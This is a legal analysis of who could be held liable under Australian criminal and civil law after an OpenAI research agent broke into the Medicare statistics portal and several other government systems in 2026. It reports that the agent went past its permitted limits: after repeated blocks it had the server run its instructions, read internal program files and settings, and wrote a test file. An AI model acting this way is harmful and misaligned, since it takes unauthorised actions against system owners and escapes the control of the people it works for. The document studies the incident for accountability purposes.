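# Legal liability for the OpenAI agent's 2026 breach of Australian government systems

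## Establishing what the agent did and what the law asks

In June 2026 an AI agent of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal, choosing each step based on the results of the last. It can search the web, open pages and send requests to servers. The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (the portal), where the public can look up aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the federal agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal separately from patient records. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to find figures on medical spending. According to OpenAI, nobody asked it to break into anything.

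Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and promised "legal consequences", as Hall reported in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (2026). By early December nobody had announced a charge, a lawsuit or a referral to the Australian Federal Police, the force that investigates federal offences. The legal difficulty is that software did what a human intruder would ordinarily do. A company started the software, but there is no public evidence that anyone there knew at the time which systems it had entered.

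Most of what the public knows comes from three sources. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) is the transcript of Albanese's answers to questions in New York on 24 September. OpenAI gave its own account four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The tabled emails are strong evidence of what people wrote and when, but because OpenAI was the author that knew what happened inside the server in June, the emails are only as reliable on that subject as what OpenAI knew.

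### From the task to the announcement

The task was ordinary. According to Albanese, OpenAI's research team used an internal model for internet research into public spending on medicine. An OpenAI spokesperson told the American broadcaster ABC News that models were looking up answers and statistics for questions about Australia during an internal evaluation, a test of what a model can do (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). The company's later post refers to "training and evaluation" together. The model was unreleased and, according to Information Age, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

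The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the portal and got in at around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia. Albanese and most of the press give the date as 18 June, which is also correct because it was then late morning on Thursday 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

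Albanese said the agent met "repeated blocks" and tried other ways to obtain the information, one of which led to unauthorised access. "Didn't accept no for an answer, if you like," he said. A lawyer should be wary of that phrase because it credits the software with a will, when the events it describes are a sequence of requests and refusals that ended in entry.

As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI noticed nothing in June. After its agents breached Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July, OpenAI reviewed "billions" of earlier training and evaluation runs. The tabled documents show only that its security team had recorded the portal incident internally by 12 August Australian time (11 or 12 August in California). OpenAI says it discovered the incident in August, so its records of the agent's actions had apparently gone unread for between six and eight weeks.

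At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, its security team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tip-offs from the public, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Albanese called both the delay and the choice of mailbox unacceptable. Whether either was unlawful depends on what reporting duties existed.

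Services Australia also took days to confirm and report the vulnerability. Its cyber security team found the email during a daily sweep of the inbox at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday 14 September the team began what it called initial validation, with work to repair and harden the system already under way. On Tuesday 15 September it confirmed that the vulnerability existed and reported the matter to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. The news reached the Prime Minister's office on the weekend of 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

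The validation of 15 September established that the portal had a weakness of the sort OpenAI had described. It did not by itself establish that the agent had used the weakness on 19 June, or what the agent had done once inside. Evidence on those points would have to come from server logs and OpenAI's own records of the run. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which indicates how much the Australian side depended on the company for the basic account of what happened.

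Albanese spoke publicly about the breach on 24 September, Australian time (still Wednesday 23 September in New York). He announced a taskforce under his own department and a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. He also said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police.

### What the agent reached and wrote

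The email of 10 September is the most exact account of the intrusion on the public record. In the passage that Information Age reproduces, OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had found a way to have the portal's server carry out instructions that arrived through the public reporting interface. It needed no private account or password. By this route the agent did three things:

- It read portions of internal program files and settings.
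- It obtained a list of files.
- It created a small test file on the server and read it back.

The third item, creating a file, is the smallest but may matter most legally, because it changes somebody else's computer, while reading a file does not. It is also the best supported. Albanese said, on advice from Services Australia, that the agent had written files to the internal server and that investigators were looking into it further. OpenAI's email mentions a single file, and no one has publicly explained the difference. It is also unclear whether the agency learned of the writing from its own logs, which would independently support OpenAI's account, or from the email, which would leave OpenAI as the only source.

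Albanese also said that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's spokesperson told ABC News that the material included "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". This summary is milder than the company's own email and omits the program files, the settings and the test file. For legal purposes, the email is the better guide because security staff wrote it for the people who had to fix the problem, and it is less flattering to OpenAI.

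OpenAI's security team also reported finding no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. This does not prove that none of these things happened, and the remaining doubt varies by item. The portal holds aggregate statistics, so the absence of patient records is expected, and Albanese likewise said that investigators did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had reached personal information. There is more doubt about credentials, because the agent read portions of settings files, where systems commonly keep the passwords they use to connect to other systems. Until a forensic examination supports it, the finding on credentials rests on OpenAI's reading of its own records.

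Some press accounts went further than this evidence. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, described the portal as containing private information, and the subheading of Hall's article refers to health care records. Neither description matches Albanese's account of a public-facing site with non-sensitive statistics, and Smalley and Greig add that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. "Non-public" is the accurate term because it covers program files and unpublished figures without suggesting medical histories.

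There is little dispute about authorisation. In a post of 28 September, OpenAI conceded that in June its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A company seldom volunteers such an admission unless it is true, and a court would be likely to give it weight. However, the statement describes several websites in general terms and does not identify which request breached which restriction.

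### Whether the agents entered other Australian systems

When Albanese first spoke about the breach, he named only the portal and said that investigators were still working out which other government systems the incident had affected. OpenAI's spokesperson was already referring to more than one body, saying that the company had notified "the organizations", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). Five days later, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), which draws on AFP and Reuters, listed four bodies whose websites and systems OpenAI had linked to the activity. On 2 October, the New South Wales Premier's Department disclosed a fifth case, saying that OpenAI had told it the day before about an entry in June into a National Parks and Wildlife Service application, according to Xinhua's *Australian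 state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

| Body | What is public about the agents' activity | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (the portal) | Read public and non-public files; wrote at least one file | OpenAI, and Albanese on the agency's advice |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried and failed to reach non-public data | Information Age, from the tabled documents |
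| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Unauthorised access, with no published detail | OpenAI and the state government |
| Victorian Department of Health | Unauthorised access, with no published detail | OpenAI |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | Gathered summary fire statistics that the service did not make public | OpenAI; the state government confirmed the notification |

Accounts differ on what happened at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five government websites, a count that reaches five only if it includes the Institute. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said that the incident there "seemed consistent with public access" and so did not meet its threshold for disclosure. The tabled documents point to a failed attempt to access non-public data. These accounts can all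 be true if the agent read the Institute's public pages, then tried and failed to get non-public data. In that case, the agents got past the limits of four Australian systems and tried to get past those of a fifth. OpenAI's account leaves out the attempt, but a failed attempt can still matter in criminal law.

Some coverage mentions "crime data", including the page summary of Ghoshal's *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (2026). This almost certainly refers to data from the Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, the only one of the five bodies that deals in crime figures. The summary also calls the data sensitive, but no published evidence supports that description. The bureau produces statistics, and nobody has disclosed whether the agent obtained anything else there. More is known about the fire service. OpenAI told ABC News that the model's queries "went beyond its intended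 use" and that the results OpenAI had reviewed contained no personal information.

At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company was still reviewing agent testing back to November 2025 and had about 50 petabytes of data to get through. The count of five incidents is therefore a minimum. The number matters in law because each entry is a separate event that needs its own proof. At present, only the portal entry has enough published detail to analyse.

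### What nobody has published

The largest gap in the public record is the prompt. "Research medical spending" is other people's paraphrase of the task. Neither the exact wording nor any standing instructions, such as a rule to stay on public pages or stop at a login screen, are public. An instruction to find the figure by any means would put OpenAI in a very different position from an instruction to respect access limits. The reward also matters, because if the evaluation gave credit only for a correct answer and didn't penalize how the agent got it, someone at OpenAI chose that design.

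It is also unclear what the "blocks" were. Albanese's word could cover a deliberate barrier, such as a password page or a filter that rejected automated traffic, or just an error message in reply to a malformed query. Whether data sits behind an access control has some bearing on Australian computer offences, so the server's replies to the agent's requests could decide part of a case.

OpenAI has said, in statements quoted by Smalley and Greig, that it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and serves web pages from stored copies, and that its current monitoring "would have detected" the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review. These statements suggest but do not establish that in June the agent had a live connection and that no alarm reached a human. OpenAI has not said what monitoring it had at the time, who was responsible for it, or whether it produced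 any signal that someone overlooked. It also has not said whether one run of one model visited all five bodies or many separate runs did, which bears on whether this was a single odd event or a pattern that someone could have noticed.

Kwon told the committee that the breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". An expert could check the technical judgment about sophistication against the logs. Whether the breach was accidental depends on what people at OpenAI intended, and so far only the company's word supports that claim. It may well be right, as no one has suggested a motive for OpenAI to break into a statistics portal. But a court would want to see the prompt, the design of the evaluation and the internal messages of the people who ran it before finding that the breach was accidental.

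### Crimes, civil claims and proof

Both criminal and civil law could apply to these facts. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes a defendant for an offence, which can lead to conviction and punishment. In a civil case, a person or body that claims to have been wronged sues whoever it blames, usually for money or for an order to do or stop doing something. The same event can lead to both. Unusually, the Commonwealth of Australia could bring both kinds of case here. It could prosecute through its Director of Public Prosecutions, and it could sue because it owned the server.

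Criminal and civil cases have different standards of proof. A prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, while a plaintiff must prove a case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If a judge thought the agent had probably got past a deliberate barrier, but saw a realistic chance that it had only stumbled on a software fault, a plaintiff who needed to prove the barrier would succeed on that point, but a prosecutor would not. Under section 140 of the Evidence Act 1995 (Cth), a court deciding a civil case must also take into account the gravity of what the plaintiff alleges, a principle that lawyers trace to the High Court's decision in *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938). A civil claim that amounted to accusing OpenAI of a computer crime would therefore need correspondingly strong evidence.

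Federal offences have a common anatomy, which Australia's Criminal Code (the schedule to the Criminal Code Act 1995) lays down in its second chapter, on the general principles of criminal responsibility. An offence consists of physical elements and fault elements. A physical element is something in the outside world: conduct, a result of conduct, or a circumstance in which the conduct or result occurs. A fault element is the state of mind that has to accompany a physical element. The Code has four standard ones:

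- *Intention*: for conduct, the person means to engage in it; for a result, the person either aims to produce it or realises that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware that a circumstance or result exists or will exist in the ordinary course of events.
- *Recklessness*: the person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it, although taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances as the person knows them.
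- *Negligence*: the person falls so far short of reasonable care, and the risk is so high, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment.

Criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that can support a civil claim, although the law calls both negligence.

For example, if it were a crime to cause a file to appear on another person's computer without permission, sending the instruction would be the conduct, the new file would be the result, and the lack of permission would be the circumstance. If a statute does not specify fault, the Code requires intention for the conduct and recklessness for the result and the circumstance. A statute can also remove the need to prove fault for a particular element. Under the default rules, a prosecutor would have to prove that a human intruder meant to send the instruction and was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk both that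 a file would appear and that she had no permission.

When the agent takes the place of a person, OpenAI's own email is still strong evidence of the physical elements. An instruction was entered, a file appeared, and the company concedes that the access was unauthorised. But it is not obvious whose state of mind could satisfy the fault elements. Fault must also be present when the conduct occurs, so what OpenAI's security team learned in August cannot establish knowledge in June.

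Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a professor at Georgetown University, told Hall that OpenAI should answer for the incident even if the intent to divulge information is unclear. Much of civil law already awards compensation on a similar basis, but for most serious criminal offences, an unclear state of mind means an acquittal.

The agent cannot be a defendant because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued. People, companies and governments have legal personality, but no Australian statute extends it to software. The agent also owns nothing with which to pay a fine or damages. The law treats its "decisions" on 19 June as events, like the movements of a machine, though they remain important evidence. Liability therefore has to rest on a person or a company. The Criminal Code applies to companies as it does to individuals, with adjustments because companies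 act through people. Rules of attribution determine whose acts and states of mind count as a company's own.

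## Deciding who could be held responsible: developer, deployer or user

A developer builds an AI model, a deployer runs it on a system with access to the outside world, and a user gives it a task. These are often different parties, and each can blame the others when the AI causes harm. OpenAI filled all three roles in the portal breach, so identifying a defendant is easier here than it will be in many later cases.

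An Australian court would decide liability by asking what each person did, knew and could have prevented, not by whether they were a developer, deployer or user. The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on "providers" and "deployers", but Australia has no equivalent statute, and neither the Criminal Code nor the law of negligence uses the terms. The labels are still useful because they usually indicate who had control. According to *When AI goes rogue*, a commentary on OpenAI's incidents by the British law firm BTO, control, safeguards and whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the risk all matter more as tools become more autonomous.

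### Why the agent itself cannot be a defendant

Patrick (2026) notes in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* that nobody can jail a bot. A legal obstacle arises before any question of punishment, because the agent is not a legal person. Software falls outside the meaning that section 2C of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 (Cth) gives to "person" in federal statutes. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". In a criminal case, a prosecutor therefore has to find the fault in whoever deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

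Australian courts came closest to this question in a patent case. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on a patent application. A Federal Court judge accepted this in 2021, but in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) the Full Court reversed the decision and held that an inventor must be a human being. Even the first judge had not treated DABUS as a legal person that could own the patent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The decision does not bind Australian courts, but they are unlikely to disagree with it.

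The agent is not a legal person, which also helps OpenAI because some of the usual rules for holding one person liable for another's wrongs do not apply. An employer in Australia is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court declined to extend this liability beyond employees. An agent is not an employee, and it cannot commit a legal wrong for which OpenAI could be held liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a similar point about American law after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by eNCA, cites his view that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least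 for now".

Criminal law has the same gap. Section 11.2 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence by another person, and section 11.3 covers someone who gets another person to carry out the conduct, such as a smuggler who uses an unwitting courier. Both sections require a second person, and the agent isn't a person. A prosecutor would have to argue that OpenAI, or someone who worked there, committed the offence directly, using the agent as an instrument. People who release computer viruses can be convicted even though the virus carries out the intrusion. But they usually intend the virus to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it wanted a spending figure.

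### One company in all three roles

Because OpenAI built the model, ran it and set its task, it cannot blame a customer for misusing its product or a supplier for selling it a defective one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age that the models had taken "actions we did not intend", which describes the company's intent but does not dispute its control of the system. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" settles liability. That defence may well defeat a criminal charge, but it is much weaker against a claim that OpenAI was careless.

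The economist John Quiggin thinks the novelty of AI has made a simple matter look hard. Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, compares the breach with the Telstra and Optus network failures that left many Australians unable to call emergency services, when nobody blamed the companies' computers. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* similarly argues that layers of automation do not erase the human decision to set a goal and deploy a system to reach it. Both are right to look to the people and companies behind the system. However, telephone companies have specific legal duties to carry emergency calls, and a regulator can penalise them if they fail. No comparable Australian rule requires an AI company to keep its agents out of other people's servers, so the case against OpenAI has to rely on general offences and general civil law. The human decision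 that led to the breach, to look up public spending on medicine, was lawful.

A lawyer would still have to name the right company as defendant. OpenAI is a group of companies, each a separate legal person. The natural defendant is the company that employed the researchers and operated the computers, which may not be the one that signs contracts with Australian customers. A local office that only made sales would not be liable for research in California just because it shared the OpenAI name. An outside contractor could also be a defendant if it had designed the evaluation or supplied the test environment.

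The Commonwealth, which owns the server, has the clearest complaint. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), first published in The Conversation, opens by noting that Medicare manages the data of more than 27 million people. That number helps to explain the public shock but does little to show who has a claim, because the portal is separate from patient records. Unless the forensic investigation finds otherwise, individual patients have lost nothing they could sue over.

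### How responsibility moves when the roles separate

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), includes an analogy from Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti. In it, someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, because the owner knew what a tiger could do. Nelson was reluctant to call AI models tigers without locks, but the analogy draws attention to whoever controls the lock. The table keeps the facts of the 19 June intrusion, including the test file on the server, but varies who was behind it. The business and the consumer are hypothetical.

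| Who controlled it | OpenAI's internal run | A business using OpenAI's paid interface | A consumer using OpenAI's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | OpenAI | The business, or its own customer | The consumer for the question; OpenAI for the standing instructions |
| Tools | OpenAI | The business, except for tools that OpenAI hosts | OpenAI |
| Network access | OpenAI | Whoever runs the tools | OpenAI |
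| Monitoring | OpenAI | Both, with different views | OpenAI |
| Relevant contract | None with a customer | Between the business and OpenAI | Between the consumer and OpenAI |

During the internal run, OpenAI controlled every means of preventing the breach. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher and chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. OpenAI's later switch to stored copies of web pages suggests that this was feasible, at least for research of this kind. There was also no customer to whom OpenAI could shift responsibility by contract. Insurance may cover some of OpenAI's costs, but it does not change who is liable.

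Suppose instead that a health consultancy in Melbourne had built a research assistant on a model that it rents through OpenAI's paid interface. The consultancy's software sends the question about medical spending to the model, makes the web requests that the model proposes and returns the portal's responses to the model. The instruction that puts the test file on the portal's server therefore comes from the consultancy's own computer. In this case, the consultancy is the deployer. It could have restricted the assistant to a list of approved websites, or had a person check anything other than an ordinary page request.

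The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended such precautions in guidance published on 24 July, advising organisations to require approval for higher-risk activities, set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do by themselves, and monitor them throughout a task. The guidance does not create an offence, but a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what a careful organisation does. That argument would be stronger against a business that deploys an agent today than against OpenAI, whose run in June took place five weeks before the guidance came out.

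OpenAI would remain exposed to liability as the developer because it trained the model and decided which requests the model should refuse. The portal's responses would pass through OpenAI's servers on their way to the model, so its monitoring could in principle detect the intrusion, although it would not see everything that the consultancy's software did. OpenAI's share of the blame would grow if it already knew that the model tended to break into websites and sold access to it without a warning. It would also grow if the consultancy used a browsing tool that OpenAI hosts, since the requests would then come from OpenAI's machines. Jeannie Paterson, an Australian law professor, divided responsibility similarly after an AI assistant exploited a gym's booking system. According to a summary by the newsletter AInauten, she argued that a deployer can be responsible for foreseeable harm that it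 did not intend, and that developers could also be exposed, depending on the circumstances.

The contract between OpenAI and the consultancy could cap what OpenAI owes the consultancy, require the consultancy to supervise its agents, or make it reimburse OpenAI for claims by outsiders. It would have little effect on Services Australia, because the Commonwealth never signed it and is not bound by it. The contract also could not move criminal guilt from one company to the other. If the consultancy were small and the contract in standard form, a court could strike out a one-sided reimbursement clause under the unfair terms rules of the Australian Consumer Law.

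Splitting the roles could also leave the Commonwealth with less money. Under the proportionate liability laws of the Australian states and territories, a defendant who carelessly caused economic loss generally pays only for its own share of the responsibility. Suppose the repair and investigation cost $400,000 and a court put 70 per cent of the responsibility on the consultancy and 30 per cent on OpenAI. The Commonwealth could recover $280,000 from the consultancy and $120,000 from OpenAI. If the consultancy had gone out of business, the Commonwealth could not collect the consultancy's share from OpenAI. If OpenAI filled all the roles, it could not divide the liability with anyone unless a court also blamed an outside contractor.

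In the last version, a consumer types a question about medical spending into OpenAI's chatbot, and the chatbot's browsing agent breaks into the portal. The consumer chose only the question. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and its position is close to the one it was in on 19 June. The consumer has committed no offence because they had no reason to think that a request for public figures would lead to a break-in. But a user who asked the chatbot to break into the portal would have the guilty mind that is hard to find in the real case, and would be using the agent as a tool.

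A case that falls between these two has already occurred in Australia. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. His first request was as innocent as a question about Medicare spending. The second is harder to judge because it depends on what he had learned by then. Neither account indicates that he knew the assistant had used a flaw to make the earlier bookings, but if he did, a prosecutor could argue that he was aware of a substantial risk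 that it would do something similar again.

Consumers can also take on more of the deployer's role than they realise. Someone who installs an agent on a home computer, gives it passwords and switches off its requests for approval has control over its tools and network access that a chatbot user lacks.

Contract terms protect OpenAI less well against consumers than against large businesses. OpenAI can ask users to promise not to misuse the chatbot, but a contract cannot exclude the Australian Consumer Law's guarantee that a supplier will provide services with due care and skill. Choosing foreign law doesn't help much. In 2017 the Full Federal Court held that Australia's consumer guarantees applied to Valve, the American company behind the Steam games store, even though its terms selected the law of Washington State. Because these rights belong to the customer, they would help a consumer wrongly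 blamed for the breach to recover costs from OpenAI, but would give Services Australia no claim.

### When an engineer or a director could be personally liable

Walsh wants OpenAI prosecuted and told Information Age that its officers "need to be held accountable", calling its cybersecurity "woeful" and the hacks easy to stop. If he is right, the company was seriously careless. That could support a civil claim, but a prosecutor would have to prove the Criminal Code's fault elements separately against each individual.

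An engineer who commits an offence at work is personally guilty of it, whether or not the employer is guilty too. The difficulty is proving what a particular engineer knew. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI read a log on 19 June showing that the agent, after several refusals, had begun sending instructions to the portal's server, and then restarted the run because the evaluation still needed an answer. A prosecutor would have a plausible case over whatever the agent did next, because restarting the run would be a deliberate act by someone aware of the risk. The case would be much weaker if the engineer had read the log and done nothing, because under section 4.3 of the Criminal Code a failure to act counts only if the offence covers it, expressly or because the law imposed a duty to act. An engineer who never opened the log would not have been aware of the intrusion, and OpenAI's account of discovering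 it in August implies that this is what happened.

A prosecutor could also try to prove awareness from what a person knew before the run. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's School of Computing Technologies, called it "a bit disingenuous" to describe the agent as misaligned, since its makers program such models to overcome obstacles. Staff who trained a model to persist must have known that it would. But a prosecutor would need evidence that the person foresaw unauthorised entry, because most persistence is harmless, such as trying another search term or page. Internal reports of earlier break-ins would be the best evidence. The attack on Hugging Face came a month too late to serve as a warning, but OpenAI's review of agent testing goes back to November 2025 and could find an earlier incident.

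Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that criminal charges over such attacks would succeed. He told Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by eNCA, that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Calo was discussing American law and the Hugging Face attack. The Australian test of recklessness is easier to meet, because awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk is enough. But the relevant knowledge may be split among several people. One person may have written the prompt, another opened the network connection and a third approved testing without the usual safeguards. A court cannot convict any of them by combining what all three knew. Whether it can combine their knowledge against the company depends on the rules of attribution.

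Directors are usually even less directly involved. A director who approved a research programme without hearing of this run did not commit the intrusion. To convict a director of aiding an offence under section 11.2, prosecutors would have to prove that the director intended to aid an offence and that another person committed it. No public evidence suggests that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or any other director knew about the run in June.

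Parliament has made it easier to hold officers liable for workplace safety failures. Under section 27 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 (Cth), officers must exercise due diligence to ensure that their organisation meets its safety duties, and an officer who fails to can be found guilty even if the organisation is never convicted. The Criminal Code's computer offences have no such provision, so Walsh's demand is easier to defend as a proposal for new law than as a description of the law in June.

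Civil law makes it easier to hold individuals liable. An employee who commits a civil wrong at work is personally liable, as is a director who directs or procures one. Plaintiffs seldom sue employees when the employer can pay, as OpenAI can.

Directors also owe their own company a duty of care under section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 (Cth), and they can breach it by exposing the company to a foreseeable breach of the law. The Federal Court applied this to Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis, the directors of the collapsed advice firm Storm Financial, and ordered them to pay $70,000 each. This duty is perhaps the closest existing match for what Walsh has in mind, since courts can penalise poor oversight without proof that a director wanted anything unlawful to happen. But the law of the place where a company was formed ordinarily governs its directors' duties to it. OpenAI was formed in the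 United States, where shareholders would be more likely than an Australian regulator to bring a claim about the board's oversight.

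## Testing the conduct against Australia's computer offences

Two offences in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code come close to describing what happened on 19 June. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data and carries up to two years in prison. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of any data by someone who is reckless about impairing data, and carries up to ten years. On the published facts, section 478.1 fits better, although OpenAI could dispute whether the portal's internal files were restricted data. Section 477.2 fits poorly because nothing suggests that a small test file put any data at risk.

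Parliament created both offences through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, when intruders were usually people. The relevant wording is in the Federal Register of Legislation's official text of the *Criminal Code Act 1995*, dated 14 March 2026. That version was still in force in June, because the next one is dated 30 June.

To convict under section 478.1, a court must find that:

- a person caused access to data, or modification of it
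- the data was restricted data
- the access or modification was unauthorised
- the person intended to cause it
- the person knew that it was unauthorised.

Section 477.2 also requires that the person knew the modification was unauthorised and was reckless about whether it would impair data. The data need not be restricted. Proving a company's intention and knowledge is a separate problem.

### Access without permission

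The Code defines access to include any output of data from a computer, copying the data to another place, and running a program. Reading the program files and settings, listing the files, and having the server carry out instructions therefore all counted as access. A prosecutor would not have to show that the agent kept a copy or that anyone at OpenAI looked at the results.

Access by a person is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. The agent is not a person, so the test is whether OpenAI or its staff were entitled to cause the access. They were entitled to cause access to the public files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal existed to let anyone download health data through an anonymous reporting endpoint (the address that receives requests from a visitor's software). OpenAI's reasons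 for wanting the data do not matter, because under section 476.2 an ulterior purpose does not by itself make access unauthorised. A charge should therefore leave out the public files and focus on the program files, the settings and the file list.

OpenAI might reply that the server was open to the public and carried out the agent's requests. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man who had closed his bank account used his old card to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check the account. The court held that the machine's paying out did not mean the bank had consented to the withdrawal. That was a theft case, but the reasoning carries over easily to a server that executes an instruction its owner never meant to accept.

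Courts in New South Wales, which has a matching definition of "unauthorised", generally look at policy documents to decide what a person was allowed to access, according to the law firm Armstrong Legal. This might be a code of conduct for employees, but for a public website it would be the terms of use, so investigators should preserve the portal's terms as they stood in June. The terms are unlikely to change the result, because OpenAI has already conceded that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

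### Whether the files were restricted data

Section 478.1 requires both that the access be unauthorised and that the data be "restricted by an access control system associated with a function of the computer". The Code does not define an access control system. A password is the obvious example, and a committee report on the Parliament of Australia website summarises an earlier version of the section under the heading "Hacking password protected data". OpenAI stated in its email that the agent needed no private account or password.

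OpenAI could therefore argue that the server had no access control system where the agent entered. The server accepted requests without checking who sent them. If the statute's wording is truly ambiguous, a court may resolve the doubt in favour of the accused, though Australian judges treat that rule as a last resort.

The prosecution's argument is stronger. The definition describes the data and does not mention how somebody reached it. If Services Australia's staff had to log in to open the program files, and the public interface offered no ordinary way to see them, an access control system restricted access to those files. That restriction still existed even though the agent found a way around the system. OpenAI's reading would also exclude much ordinary hacking from section 478.1, since intruders often exploit a flaw to avoid needing a password. The committee's heading carries little weight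 because it is only a label in a summary.

Comparison with the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, modestly supports this reading. Article 2 requires member countries to criminalise access to a computer "without right". According to the Council of Europe's comparison of the treaty with Australian law, a country may also require that the offender infringe security measures. Australia's Parliament instead limited section 478.1 by reference to how the computer protects the data. The prosecution would not have to identify a particular security measure that the agent broke.

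It would still need evidence that the server restricted access to the files, because a file can be non-public without being restricted. For example, an unprotected file at an address that no page links to is non-public in the everyday sense, but no system restricts access to it. Nobody has published how the portal protected its program files or which accounts could open them. Services Australia can answer both questions from its own records, without OpenAI's help.

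The "repeated blocks" that Albanese described might also help to prove that the data was restricted. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed "access controls", and the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page refers to "access blocks". If "access controls" were a technician's finding, it would be strong evidence of restriction, but it appears to be a journalist's paraphrase of Albanese. Whether the blocks help to prove restriction therefore depends on what they were.

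| What a "block" might have been | Would it show that data was restricted? |
|---|---|
| A login page, or a refusal for lack of permission, in front of internal files | Yes, very probably |
| A filter that rejected suspicious instructions | Probably, if it protected the internal files |
| A check that turned automated visitors away from public pages | Doubtful |
| A published request that automated visitors stay away | No, because nothing enforces it |
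| An error message in reply to a badly formed query | No |

The check on automated visitors is the hardest of these to classify. It blocks software, but anyone with a browser can read the figures behind it, and it would be odd if a person committed a crime by having software fetch a page that she could lawfully read herself. A court might say that the check controls traffic to the site and doesn't restrict access to the data. Even if the court found that it did restrict access, the offence would concern public statistics, and a prosecutor would have a stronger case over the program files.

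It is also possible that some of the blocks were on another system. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and a refusal there does not show how the portal protected its files.

### The test file and the ten-year offence

The Code defines modification to include "an addition to the data" held in a computer. The test file was an addition, however small. A court is unlikely to accept the objection, which OpenAI could raise, that a new file leaves existing data unchanged. By that reasoning, planting a malicious program on a server would not be a modification either, as long as it overwrote nothing.

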